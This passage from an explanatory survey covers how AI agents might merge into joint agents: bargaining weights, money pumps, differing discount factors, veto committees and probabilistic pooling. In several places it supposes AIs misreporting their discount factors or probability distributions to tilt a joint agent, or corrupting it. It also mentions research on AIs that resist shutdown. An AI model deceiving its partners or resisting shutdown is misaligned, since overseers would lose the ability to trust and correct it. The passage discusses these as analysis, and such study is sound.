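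The example relies on the flat frontier discussed earlier. One reader replied that people whose utility is linear would be happy with the third agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two situations are equally likely. In one, the ingredients could make 100 cakes for Alice or 80 for Bob, and in the other these figures are reversed. If Alice and Bob always split the ingredients equally, each expects 45 cakes. An agent with equal weights gives all the ingredients to whoever would get more cakes from them, so each has an even chance of 100 cakes and expects 50. Each may end up with nothing, but neither minds the risk because their utility is linear in cakes.

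Slepnev replied that every merger on the Pareto frontier produces an agent that maximises some weighted sum of the original AIs' utilities, and that the AIs need a coin toss only where the frontier is flat. Slepnev expects curved frontiers to be more common, because realistic agents want more complex things than as much of one cake as possible.

Ngo accepted the first reader's points but thought the approach breaks down quickly when bargaining is less than ideal. Parties that don't trust each other may keep some separate power, even if that is less efficient. This is a reason to avoid a full merger, but it doesn't show that a trusted joint agent should violate independence.

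Ngo's concern about unforeseen situations is more relevant to the axiom. Suppose Alice and Bob expect the two situations to be equally likely, but after the merger a new oven means that the same ingredients always make more cakes for Alice than for Bob. The agent with equal weights would then give Bob nothing. An agent that applied Nash's rule afresh in each situation would always split the ingredients equally and so protect Bob. But if the original expectations were correct, applying Nash's rule this way would give each of them an average of 45 cakes, compared with 50 under equal weights. Alice and Bob have to weigh this loss against the risk that they have misjudged the future.

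### A random choice of agent and an agent that prefers randomness

Ngo points out that Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted average of utilities, not a lottery over several weighted averages, and infers that even a coin toss isn't strictly allowed. But the theorem applies only to the merged agent, and the founders toss the coin before that agent exists, as in the earlier remedy for paperclips and staples. Each founder can prefer the toss to its own fallback without violating any axiom.

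Diamond's example, Ngo's cake, and the paperclips and staples all give founders a reason to choose the joint agent at random. If the founders can hold the lottery before they create the agent, these examples don't show that the finished agent should prefer lotteries. Garrabrant's argument is about how an agent should act after it learns what has happened, but fixed weights can produce the behaviour he recommends in that example.

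The best case for building in a preference for lotteries concerns disputes the founders didn't foresee. Suppose the joint agent finds a unique artifact that can serve only one member's goal. If its weights make the two uses equally valuable, a coherent agent could toss a coin to break the tie. But if one use were even slightly more valuable, it would choose that one. An agent with Diamond's preference would still toss the coin, accepting a small loss to do so. The founders might want this protection if they feared such finds would keep favouring the same side. If they expected luck to even out, both would do better without it.

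### Could someone exploit the agent?

The standard objection to violating independence is that a trader could exploit the agent with a series of offers. Suppose Alice and Bob in the California story judge each decision afresh. A trader tells them that if the job falls through, he will offer to swap Atlanta for Boston, unless they pay a small fee now to cancel that offer. They know they would accept the swap, because by then Boston would score 8 and Atlanta only 3. If they don't pay, they expect to end up with the plan that scores 17.6. If they pay, they keep the plan that scores 18.04, minus the fee. So they pay, even though they could have kept the better plan for free by refusing the swap.

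Philosophers call this a money pump. *On The Independence Axiom* explains a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, which shows that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. The essay recommends keeping the first condition and giving up the second. The couple would then stick to Atlanta and refuse both the fee and the swap. This approach is called resolute choice, a theory Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book.

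The essay originally suggested that an agent could also avoid money pumps by predicting its own later choices and planning around them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that such an agent may still pay for something it could have kept for free, as the couple does when it pays the fee. The essay now acknowledges this.

Critics of resolute choice argue that it is irrational to follow a plan that one now prefers, all things considered, to abandon. Defenders can answer with an example from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, would rather toss a coin than choose between them. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother gives her the treat instead of tossing again. The critics reply that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting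 it unfairly, so the mother never violated independence. The two sides describe her preferences differently but agree that she should give Abigail the treat.

Judging each choice afresh can leave a group worse off even without a trader. Epstein and Segal give an example in which two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to each, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The group maximises the product of their expected utilities, so it tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is 10/2 + 2 = 7.

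Under this plan, the winner of the toss would have 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. If the group applied its rule again after the toss, it would give the loser all the money, because that would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30. The rule is meant to be fair to both people, but if they knew before the toss that the group would reapply it, each would expect only (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5, instead of (12 + 2)/2 = 7 under the plan.

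Epstein and Segal solve this by changing the rule after the toss to account for the chance the loser had. In the example, the group then maximises u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where person 1 is the winner. The original plan scores 172 and giving the loser all the money scores 156, so the group keeps to the plan. The same method answers the objection that a group which likes coin tosses would keep tossing for ever. They think the case for this kind of consistency is much stronger for groups than for individuals.

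AIs could build such a rule into a joint agent, which would have to remember each member's earlier chances, whereas a coherent agent with equal weights would not. If the founders tossed a coin for the health first and then built the coherent agent, it would also split the money equally, because 12 + 2 is more than 10 + 3.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) continue the debate about exploitation with a new money pump against agents that treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Unlike the usual arguments, it doesn't depend on rational agents expecting to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Daniel Ellsberg's classic case of ambiguity aversion uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on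 "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

A geometrically rational joint agent can have the same preferences if its members disagree about the odds. Suppose both members want to win the bet, but one thinks the chance of black is 1/6 and the other thinks it is 1/2. The geometric mean of their probabilities is higher for red (0.33) than for black (0.29), but also higher for "black or yellow" (0.67) than for "red or yellow" (0.65). Founders who chose the geometric rule to be fair about goals could therefore also get an agent that is averse to ambiguity, and Elga and Gustafsson argue that such agents can be exploited.

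## Merging agents with different time preferences, 2023

A joint agent may act for centuries, and its founders can disagree about how much the later centuries matter. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 a day, for example, values a reward in two days at 81% of the same reward today. In Rubinstein's bargaining game, discount factors affected how the parties split the gain. After a merger, they can also make the joint agent keep abandoning its plans, even if both founders always stick to their own.

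An agent is dynamically consistent if it will still want to follow its current plan when the time comes to act. Any single agent with a constant discount factor has this property. If it now prefers 15 units on day 101 to 10 units on day 100, it will still have that preference on day 100, because the passing days change both values by the same factor.

### Work and play

Pitis describes an agent that chooses between work and play every day. One party values each day of play at 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other values each day of work at 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The joint agent adds up the two parties' discounted values.

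| Plan | Value to the play party | Value to the work party | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same four plans with the same values, so it will play again. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest sum in the table.

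The work party expected 2.70 and gets nothing, while the play party gets 1.00 instead of 0.50. Different weights wouldn't fix this, because an agent that decides afresh every day will always play if the play party's weight is above 3/8 and always work if it is below. A daily lottery doesn't help either. If the agent plays with probability p each day, the two parties' payoffs sum to 3 − 2p. That sum is highest when the agent never plays, and even then it is less than the 3.20 the parties expected in total.

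### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proved that the problem is general. The theorem has four conditions:

- The parties and the joint agent all satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- They are all dynamically consistent.
- They all judge the future by the present state of the world, however that state came about.
- Whenever every party is indifferent between two options, so is the joint agent.

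A joint agent cannot meet all four conditions if it gives weight to parties with different goals and different discount factors, but it can if it ignores all but one party.

The third condition makes the agent Markovian, meaning that the past affects its future behavior only through the present state. In the example, the world looks the same on Tuesday as on Monday, so a Markovian agent that played on Monday also plays on Tuesday.

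The proof combines two formulas for the joint agent's values. Harsanyi's theorem requires them to be a weighted sum of the parties' values. The second and third conditions require the value of any plan to be today's reward plus the discounted value of the rest of the plan, with a single discount factor. For example, one possible future beginning tomorrow might be worth 1 to the play party and 0 to the work party, and another might be worth 0 to the play party and 1 to the work party. If the parties have equal weights, the joint agent will be indifferent between these futures tomorrow, so consistency requires it to be indifferent today. But today the first is worth 0.5 to the play party and the second is worth 0.9 to the work party, so the weighted sum favours the second. The two formulas are compatible only if the parties' discount factors are equal.

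### Jackson and Yariv's earlier result

Economists had found the same conflict in groups of people. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household in which Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. Both enjoy the same things, and they maximise the sum of their discounted utilities. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they change their minds and take the 10.

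This pattern is called present bias. Over the first day, the household discounts as if its factor were 0.65. Over later days the factor rises towards 0.8, because Constantine soon gives those days little weight. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of people who differ only in patience has this bias. They also prove that any smooth collective utility function, whether or not it is a weighted sum, must use one member's discount factor if it follows unanimous preferences and is time-consistent. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator. They note a resemblance to Mongin's results on beliefs, with dates in place of uncertain events and discount factors in place of probabilities.

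A compromise discount factor fails for the same reason. The table adapts one of their examples, using invented quantities of a resource that benefits every AI equally, such as shared computing power.

| Schedule | Units in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value at a discount factor of 0 | Value at 1/2 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

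Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0 and one with a discount factor of 1 build a joint agent that uses 1/2. The joint agent picks A over B, although both original AIs prefer B. Voting doesn't solve the problem when more than two AIs merge. If three AIs have the three discount factors in the table, one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and another prefers A to C. The version of the paper published in 2015 extends this result to non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

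### A joint agent with a memory

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two requirements. The group must stick to its plans, and it must rank possible futures the same way at every date, which is called time invariance. A single agent with a constant discount factor meets both requirements. A group can stick to its plans if it gives up time invariance.

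To do so, it multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor at every step. If party i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor dᵢ, its weight after t steps is proportional to

wᵢ × dᵢᵗ

Ma (2023), in a correction published under the same title, confirmed that this rule always works, but gave an example in which another rule also works. Pitis arrived at the same remedy for artificial agents and calculated that it requires one extra parameter per party.

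In the work and play example, the parties start with equal weights, but after the first day the play party's weight is 0.5 and the work party's is 0.9. Another day of play now scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent goes to work as planned. The play party's share of the total weight keeps shrinking, from 0.36 after one day to 0.05 after five and 0.003 after ten.

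The weights here shift towards the more patient party even if nobody learns anything, whereas in Critch's theorem they shift towards the party that predicts better. Equivalently, the agent keeps its weights fixed and discounts every reward from the day of the merger. If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to track the time since the merger. If they depended on events, it would have to keep a running total of the discounting for each party.

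The distinction between consistency and time invariance also affects how to interpret an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which participants chose rewards for other people. The researchers assigned each recipient a discount factor, used tokens of different colours to represent different dates, and paid the recipient less for later colours according to that factor. Three-quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2% made time-consistent choices by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), an earlier version of their own paper, Millner and Heal object that the participants never got to revisit a partly completed plan. The participants were more patient about distant dates than near ones, as anyone adding up those recipients' values would be. The experiment can't show whether they would have broken their plans.

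### How much the agent has to remember

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory can be necessary even when the parties want exactly the same things. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate once, in which case each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

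| When they renovate | Value to Alice ($ million) | Value to Bob ($ million) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would. Waiting exactly two years gives the highest sum, but the agent has to keep track of how long it has waited. An agent that started afresh every year would always want to wait two more years, so it would never renovate. Even if it foresaw this, it wouldn't renovate at once, because that gives a lower sum than any delay, even an endless one. A memoryless agent does a little better than never renovating if it renovates with probability 1/4 each year, for an expected sum of 13.67.

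Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent needs no memory beyond a step counter to reach the highest sum. After a limited number of steps, the best joint plan is the one the most patient party would choose alone, with the other parties' preferences used only to break ties. An agent can calculate the whole plan efficiently unless some discount factors are nearly equal. An agent without a memory gets a worse result, and finding the best plan for it is NP-hard.

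When two AIs have nearly equal discount factors, the less patient one loses influence slowly, so they would have to plan much further ahead than two AIs with very different factors. In one example, the more patient party's interests take 762 steps to prevail when the factors are about 0.526 and 0.524, and 120,324 steps when they are about 0.50251 and 0.50249.

### Why the impatient party agrees, and later regrets it

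An impatient AI can benefit from giving up its later influence. Suppose a paperclip AI discounts the future at 1% a year and a thumbtack AI at 3%. Together, their mines yield one unit of metal a year, which they must use that year. Apart from the delay, each AI values every unit equally. If they always split the metal evenly, the paperclip AI values its share at about 50 units of present metal, and the thumbtack AI values its own at about 17.

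If the thumbtack AI instead gets all the metal for the first 35 years and the paperclip AI gets all of it afterwards, the values rise to about 70 and 22, so both AIs are better off. A joint agent will follow this schedule if the thumbtack AI starts with a weight of 2/3 and the paperclip AI with 1/3. The ratio moves by about 2% a year in the paperclip AI's favour, so the weights become equal after about 35 years.

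On the day of the merger, the thumbtack AI values all the metal after year 35 at about 12 units, but by its preferences in year 35, the same metal is worth 33. If it still existed as a separate agent then, it would want to return to the original weights, which would give it another 35 years of metal. A joint agent that reset its weights every year would make only thumbtacks, just as Pitis's agent only plays. The paperclip AI would do better to refuse the merger than to accept this design.

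Shutting down the original AIs isn't enough to prevent this, because the joint agent could reset the weights on its own. The founders have to build the original schedule into its goals and check that the agent will keep measuring time from the agreed date. They also need to know each other's real discount factors. If the starting weights are already fixed and the thumbtack AI then falsely claims to discount at 1%, its weight stays at 2/3 and the joint agent makes thumbtacks forever.

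A planner that can't bind its later decisions has to settle for a plan it will still be willing to follow. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) studies this problem for a company whose shareholders have different discount rates. The planner who sets the dividends is time-inconsistent even if it only averages the shareholders' discounted values.

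Keeping to the schedule may also seem fairer. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally and returns ten years later. Ada has spent most of her half, and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who ranks futures the same way at every date would now give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. They also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which found considerable support for a model in which the weights of household members shift over time, as they do under Millner and Heal's rule.

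The case for the original schedule is weaker when the parties change. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation finds enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract, and they have no reason to use weights that an earlier generation chose. Pitis calls the founders' lasting control a first-period dictatorship, and discusses "historical discounting", which makes past preferences count for less. But if the parties stay the same, gradually reducing the original schedule's influence would again give them a reason to revise the plan. An AI that joined the merger a century later could instead bargain for its own starting weight, on a schedule that began the day it joined, while the ratio between the older members' weights still followed the original schedule.

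## Joint agents that keep their members distinct, 2019 to 2026

The joint agents described so far replace their founders, so no founder remains to object once the agent is running. In another kind of merger, the members survive inside the joint agent and take part in its decisions. The simplest example is a committee in which every member has a veto.

### A committee of vetoes

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such a committee describes many real systems better than a single utility function does. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the idea with two people, John and David, who share a pizza. When they are offered a pizza with a different topping in exchange, they accept only if both prefer the new one.

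| Utility to | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David's committee will swap mushroom for pepperoni. It won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David does. It also won't swap pepperoni and anchovy in either direction. Its preferences therefore violate completeness, the first of the four axioms of expected utility.

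This is different from indifference. If the pair were indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, and between anchovy and pepperoni, then mushroom and pepperoni would have the same utility, but both people prefer pepperoni. An indifferent agent would also switch toppings for a cent, but David won't trade anchovy for mushroom plus a cent.

Every swap this committee accepts raises both members' utilities, so no series of swaps can leave either member worse off or bring back a topping they have given up. Wentworth also showed in 2019 that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, match those of some veto committee. He gave financial markets as an example. Traders accept only deals that benefit them, but the market as a whole has no utility function, because the deals it will accept depend on who holds the wealth.

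The committee can still miss an outcome that both members prefer. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy and later to swap anchovy for pepperoni, but never to swap mushroom directly for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza although both would rather have pepperoni.

### Contracting towards a single goal

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members would foresee this and sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The committee then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

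John or David might lose if one kind of swap came up much more often than the other. They can correct for this by drawing lots when they sign to decide whether each veto lapses. In an invented example, they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four better toppings. John's veto then lapses for certain, and David's lapses with a probability of 2/3.

| Final topping | Chance with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
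|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Pepperoni | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| Anchovy | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Sausage | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The only change is that some probability shifts from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises both expected utilities from 3.23 to 3.28.

Such a contract is available whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If there is no such trio, the committee's preferences already fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of expected utility maximisers has an incentive to keep contracting until it becomes a single maximiser. The members would still have to bargain over the terms. In the example, John and David both gain if David's veto lapses with any probability above 5/12, but if it is certain to lapse, John gains seven times as much as David.

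Wentworth and Lorell point out some weaknesses in their argument. The members ignore the future when they judge a swap, yet they sign the contract only for its sake. They also need to agree on which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no odds that both find attractive, although they could then bet on their disagreement.

### Must the committee become coherent?

The argument matters to Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AIs that don't resist being shut down. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the committee only needs a better rule than the short-sighted veto. Under his rule, the committee rejects any sequence of swaps if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. A committee that knew both offers were coming would accept anchovy to get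 pepperoni, without a contract and without ranking anchovy against either topping. A committee that didn't know they were coming would never notice what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley then extended the rule to treat an uncertain future as a lottery. He gave the example of someone who can't compare a career in accountancy with one in music. This person may still be unable to compare ordinary accountancy with an offer of the music career plus a small chance of an accountancy job that pays a dollar more. Choosing ordinary accountancy is then no mistake, even though the other choice might have led to the slightly better-paid accountancy job.

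Philosophers disagree about whether agents like John and David should sign. Their contract improves their overall chances, but whenever it changes the result of a particular series of offers, they get a topping that one of them likes less. Someone who looks only at final outcomes could therefore decline to sign. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that one must prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes, which favours signing. If the members are expected utility maximisers, as in a merger, this doubt doesn't arise, because the contract raises every member's expected utility.

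In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalizes the case against forced coherence. His agent considers whole plans, keeps those that are acceptable at the time, and rules out any that an equally available plan had already beaten. He proves that such an agent can keep its preferences incomplete without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

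A remaining worry is that each arbitrary choice might commit the agent a little further, until it behaves like a maximiser. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water and picks a direction at random. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have chosen either direction at the start. For agents that discover new options along the way, he proves that the number of options they can't compare limits how complete their preferences can become. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this merely moves all the completion to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

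Thornley and Petersen's arguments show that an agent can avoid obvious waste without adopting a utility function. But AIs planning a merger want more than that. The joint agent in the earlier example had four options, worth (1, 0), (0.9, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1) to its two members. None of these is better than another for both members, so an arbitrary choice could land on any of them. If each is equally likely, the members expect 0.575 and 0.525. If they instead tossed a coin between the two middle options, they would expect 0.65 and 0.55. So a committee that chooses arbitrarily can be safe from exploitation even when a contract would make both members better off.

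### Bargaining over procedures instead of outcomes

In 2025 Richard Ngo proposed another reason for joint agents to keep their members distinct, which is that the members can't trust each other. He calls the approach coalitional agency. It follows from his cake argument against weighted sums, but it mainly addresses what happens when members can lie or break their word.

The members' goals are private, so an agent that adds up their utilities has to rely on their reports. A deal made by lottery is also hard to keep, because the loser of the coin toss gains nothing by honouring it. Earlier proposals avoided this by having the AIs hand over all their resources before the toss, but that requires a machine they both trust.

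A series of small lotteries can be easier to enforce than one large one. Suppose two equally strong AIs must share 100 planets, each useful only as a whole, and a war would destroy a fifth of whatever they fought over. If a single coin toss decides who gets all the planets, the loser gets nothing by keeping its word but would get 40 planets on average by fighting. If they toss a coin for each planet in turn, an AI that loses the first toss can still expect to win 49.5 of the other 99, so it does better to keep its word.

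The loser of the last toss has nothing more to gain from keeping its promise, and if both AIs expect a fight at that stage, they lose their reason to keep their earlier promises too. They can prevent this by leaving something to share afterwards. If they set aside metal worth five planets to split evenly, the loser of the last toss gets 2.5 planets' worth by keeping its promise and 2.4 by fighting for everything that remains. This assumes that the planets an AI has already won don't make it much stronger.

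More broadly, Ngo argues that members can agree on procedures for making decisions but not on an outcome for every situation, because they can't list in advance all the situations they will face. For example, each member might control one type of decision, or they might vote, or let one member choose which other member decides. Ngo wants these procedures to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. He suggests members could use the Nash bargaining solution to choose among procedures, but he leaves open how they would find the best one.

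### Cutting, bidding, betting and voting

Ngo's best-known example is the cake-sharing rule in which one person cuts and the other chooses. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, Alice cuts it into equal halves and each gets one. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would not guarantee an equal split, whatever the weights.

The rule is less simple when the parties value things differently. In the first section's example, one deposit yields 2 million paperclips or 1 million thumbtacks, and the other yields 1 million paperclips or 2 million thumbtacks. The paperclip AI divides the metal into two piles, and the thumbtack AI chooses one.

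| How the paperclip AI divides the metal | Paperclips (millions) | Thumbtacks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each deposit in each pile | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three-quarters of the first deposit against everything else | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| First deposit against second | 2 | 2 |
| First deposit and almost a quarter of the second against the rest | 2.25 | 1.5 |

The first two divisions are safe for the paperclip AI, because both piles are worth the same to it. The last two would give it more paperclips, but it has to predict which pile the other AI will take. If it guessed wrong about the third division, it would make only 1 million paperclips.

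The chooser does best by taking the pile it prefers. It may want to hide its preferences beforehand, because the cutter's best move depends on what the cutter knows about them. Cut-and-choose guarantees each side half of the total, as that side values it, but by the strict definition it is not incentive-compatible for the cutter.

Ngo suggests auctions for choosing between plans. If the joint agent carried out the plan with the highest claimed value, every member would exaggerate. In an auction, members bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns, so a member that bids more than it expects to earn can expect a loss if it wins. This limits exaggeration, but the bids don't always reveal true values. If one plan is worth 10 units to its backer and a rival plan is worth 7 to its own, and the winner pays its own bid, the first backer will try to bid just over 7. If the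 winner of a one-off sealed auction instead pays the second-highest bid, both backers do best by bidding their true values.

A reader objected that a member might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later. Auctions also require a currency, and members that want different things would have to bargain over how much of it each starts with, just as they would over weights.

Ngo favours markets for making predictions. A share pays 1 unit if some event happens. A member that gives the event a 70% chance will buy at any price below 0.70, and one that thinks the event is less likely than the price implies will sell. A small trader has no reason to act on anything but its real belief, but one that can influence the event may bet on it and then cause it.

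Members that predict well grow richer, much as they gain weight under Critch's theorem, which Ngo takes as support for his approach. In Critch's cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal wealth and each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. The price of a share in "the cake is red" settles at 0.50. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with 90% of the wealth and Bob with 10%, which are exactly their weights under Critch's formula.

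Markets can't settle disagreements about goals, because no later event proves a goal right. Ngo suggests settling these by random ballot, which Newberry and Ord proposed for a parliament of moral theories. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. A member acting alone does best to vote for its real favourite, because its vote only raises the chance of the option it votes for.

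Members can do better by making deals. Suppose two members with equal votes have different favourite options, each worth 1 to its supporter and 0 to the other member, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. If each votes for its favourite, each expects 0.5. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. But a member that breaks the deal while the other keeps it expects 0.85 and leaves the other with 0.35. They therefore need a way to enforce the deal. Ngo acknowledges that members have reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

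Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers bargaining over procedures would often agree on some combination of markets, auctions and votes. The market prices would serve as the joint agent's beliefs, and the vote results as its goals. He describes the work as vague and tentative, and has not proved the conjecture.

### Unclaimed gains and missing trust

The main objection to such procedures is that they miss some worthwhile trades. When the members' valuations are private, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can guarantee that every such trade happens. This result conflicts with Slepnev's argument that merging AIs should always reach the Pareto frontier.

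Ngo answers with the example of a married couple who each make some decisions alone. If they can't talk first, their choices may clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account. But the other would have to trust the decider to keep doing so once they had all the power. Ngo expects both to keep some power and accept the inefficiency, as countries do with democratic competition.

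The disagreement is about how much the parties can trust each other. Suppose each of the AIs with two deposits can guarantee itself 1.5 million items through cut-and-choose. With a full merger, each would make 2 million, or nothing if the other side had corrupted the joint agent. Each should merge only if it thinks the chance of corruption is below 25%.

Dai pointed to secure joint construction, which would lower that chance. Ngo thought this would help only if each AI's code contained an explicit utility function that the builders could combine. If an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other side can verify which network it is getting but still not know its goals. The parties could still build a joint agent that consults both networks, but they would need rules for how it uses them, which is Ngo's starting point.

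### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove when every member can benefit from joining a larger agent. They presented the result at the machine learning conference ICML, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. This idea comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. For example, an agent that wants to stroke cats assigns a high probability to stroking one.

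Lee and colleagues define the utility of an outcome to an agent as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, because language models learn by maximising the log probability of their training text. An outcome with a probability of 90% is worth −0.11, and one with a probability of 10% is worth −2.30. A joint agent pools its members' distributions by weighted average (linear pooling) or by weighted product (logarithmic pooling, the geometric method that Dietrich defends). A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

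With only two outcomes, it is impossible for one of two members to benefit without the other losing. Suppose the members give outcome A probabilities of x₁ and x₂, and the pool gives it x, which always lies between them. Member i's gain is

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

If the members favour different outcomes, pooling moves each away from its favourite, and both lose. If both favour A, the more confident one loses. For example, if they give A probabilities of 90% and 60% and have equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives A about 79%. The less confident member gains 0.08 and the more confident one loses 0.25.

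Linear pooling fails with any number of outcomes. Lee and colleagues explain that it amounts to a random dictatorship, in which the joint agent picks a member with probability equal to its weight and draws the outcome from that member's distribution. Each member therefore risks an outcome that another member likes but it considers nearly unthinkable. A short calculation confirms that the members can't all gain. The entropy of a weighted average of distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies, so the weighted average of the members' gains is never above zero.

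Logarithmic pooling can benefit every agent if there are at least three outcomes. In a construction from the paper's appendix, all the agents favour one shared outcome, and each gives a small probability to a private outcome that the others consider very unlikely. The table shows the calculation for two equally weighted agents, each giving its private outcome a 10% probability.

| | First agent | Second agent | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
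|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| First agent's private outcome | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Second agent's private outcome | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Expected utility of each agent | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.561 | −0.204 |

Under the logarithmic pool, each agent nearly vetoes the other's private outcome, and would veto it completely by giving it a probability of exactly zero. Most of the probability taken from the private outcomes goes to the outcome both agents like best.

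Lee and colleagues prove that some groups of agents can't merge in this way, because no choice of weights benefits every member. They also show that when an agent made up of smaller agents benefits from joining a group, one of its own members may still lose. A coalition could therefore join a merger that one of its members would have vetoed.

These theorems apply only partly to AIs with resources, because the agents in the theorems draw outcomes at random from their distributions instead of choosing the best one. In the table, an expected utility maximiser in sole control would always pick the shared outcome and get −0.106, which is better than either pool. Two such maximisers would already agree on what to do. The gain in the example comes from making the agents less random, not from saving the costs of trade or war.

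The theorem also assumes an unusually good fallback for each agent, in which its own distribution alone decides what happens. A real AI that refuses to merge still faces its rivals. Suppose two equally strong AIs would otherwise fight for control, and the winner's distribution would decide the outcome. Linear pooling with equal weights gives each exactly what it would expect from a fight that wasted no resources. If fighting would waste any, both prefer the pool, even though the theorem shows that they can't both do better than they would with sole control.

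The theorems also take the members' distributions as given, so they don't meet Ngo's requirement that members have no reason to lie. If the first agent in the table claims to give the second's private outcome a probability of one in a million, and adds the difference to the shared outcome, its true expected utility rises from −0.204 to −0.133. The lie also helps the second agent in this case, but agents with different favourite outcomes could use the same tactic against each other.

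Lee and colleagues developed the theory mainly for competing tendencies inside a single neural network. They caution that the members in their model may not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network.

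## Whether many AIs would merge into one, 2008 to 2026

If two AIs gain by merging, the agent they form may gain by merging with a third. In 2008 Dai suggested that any society of AIs may keep merging voluntarily until a single agent is left, which would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. The amount of negotiation and enforcement that merging could avoid grows quickly with the number of AIs. A hundred AIs that all trade with one another form 4,950 pairs, each with its own deals, but they could become one agent in 99 mergers.

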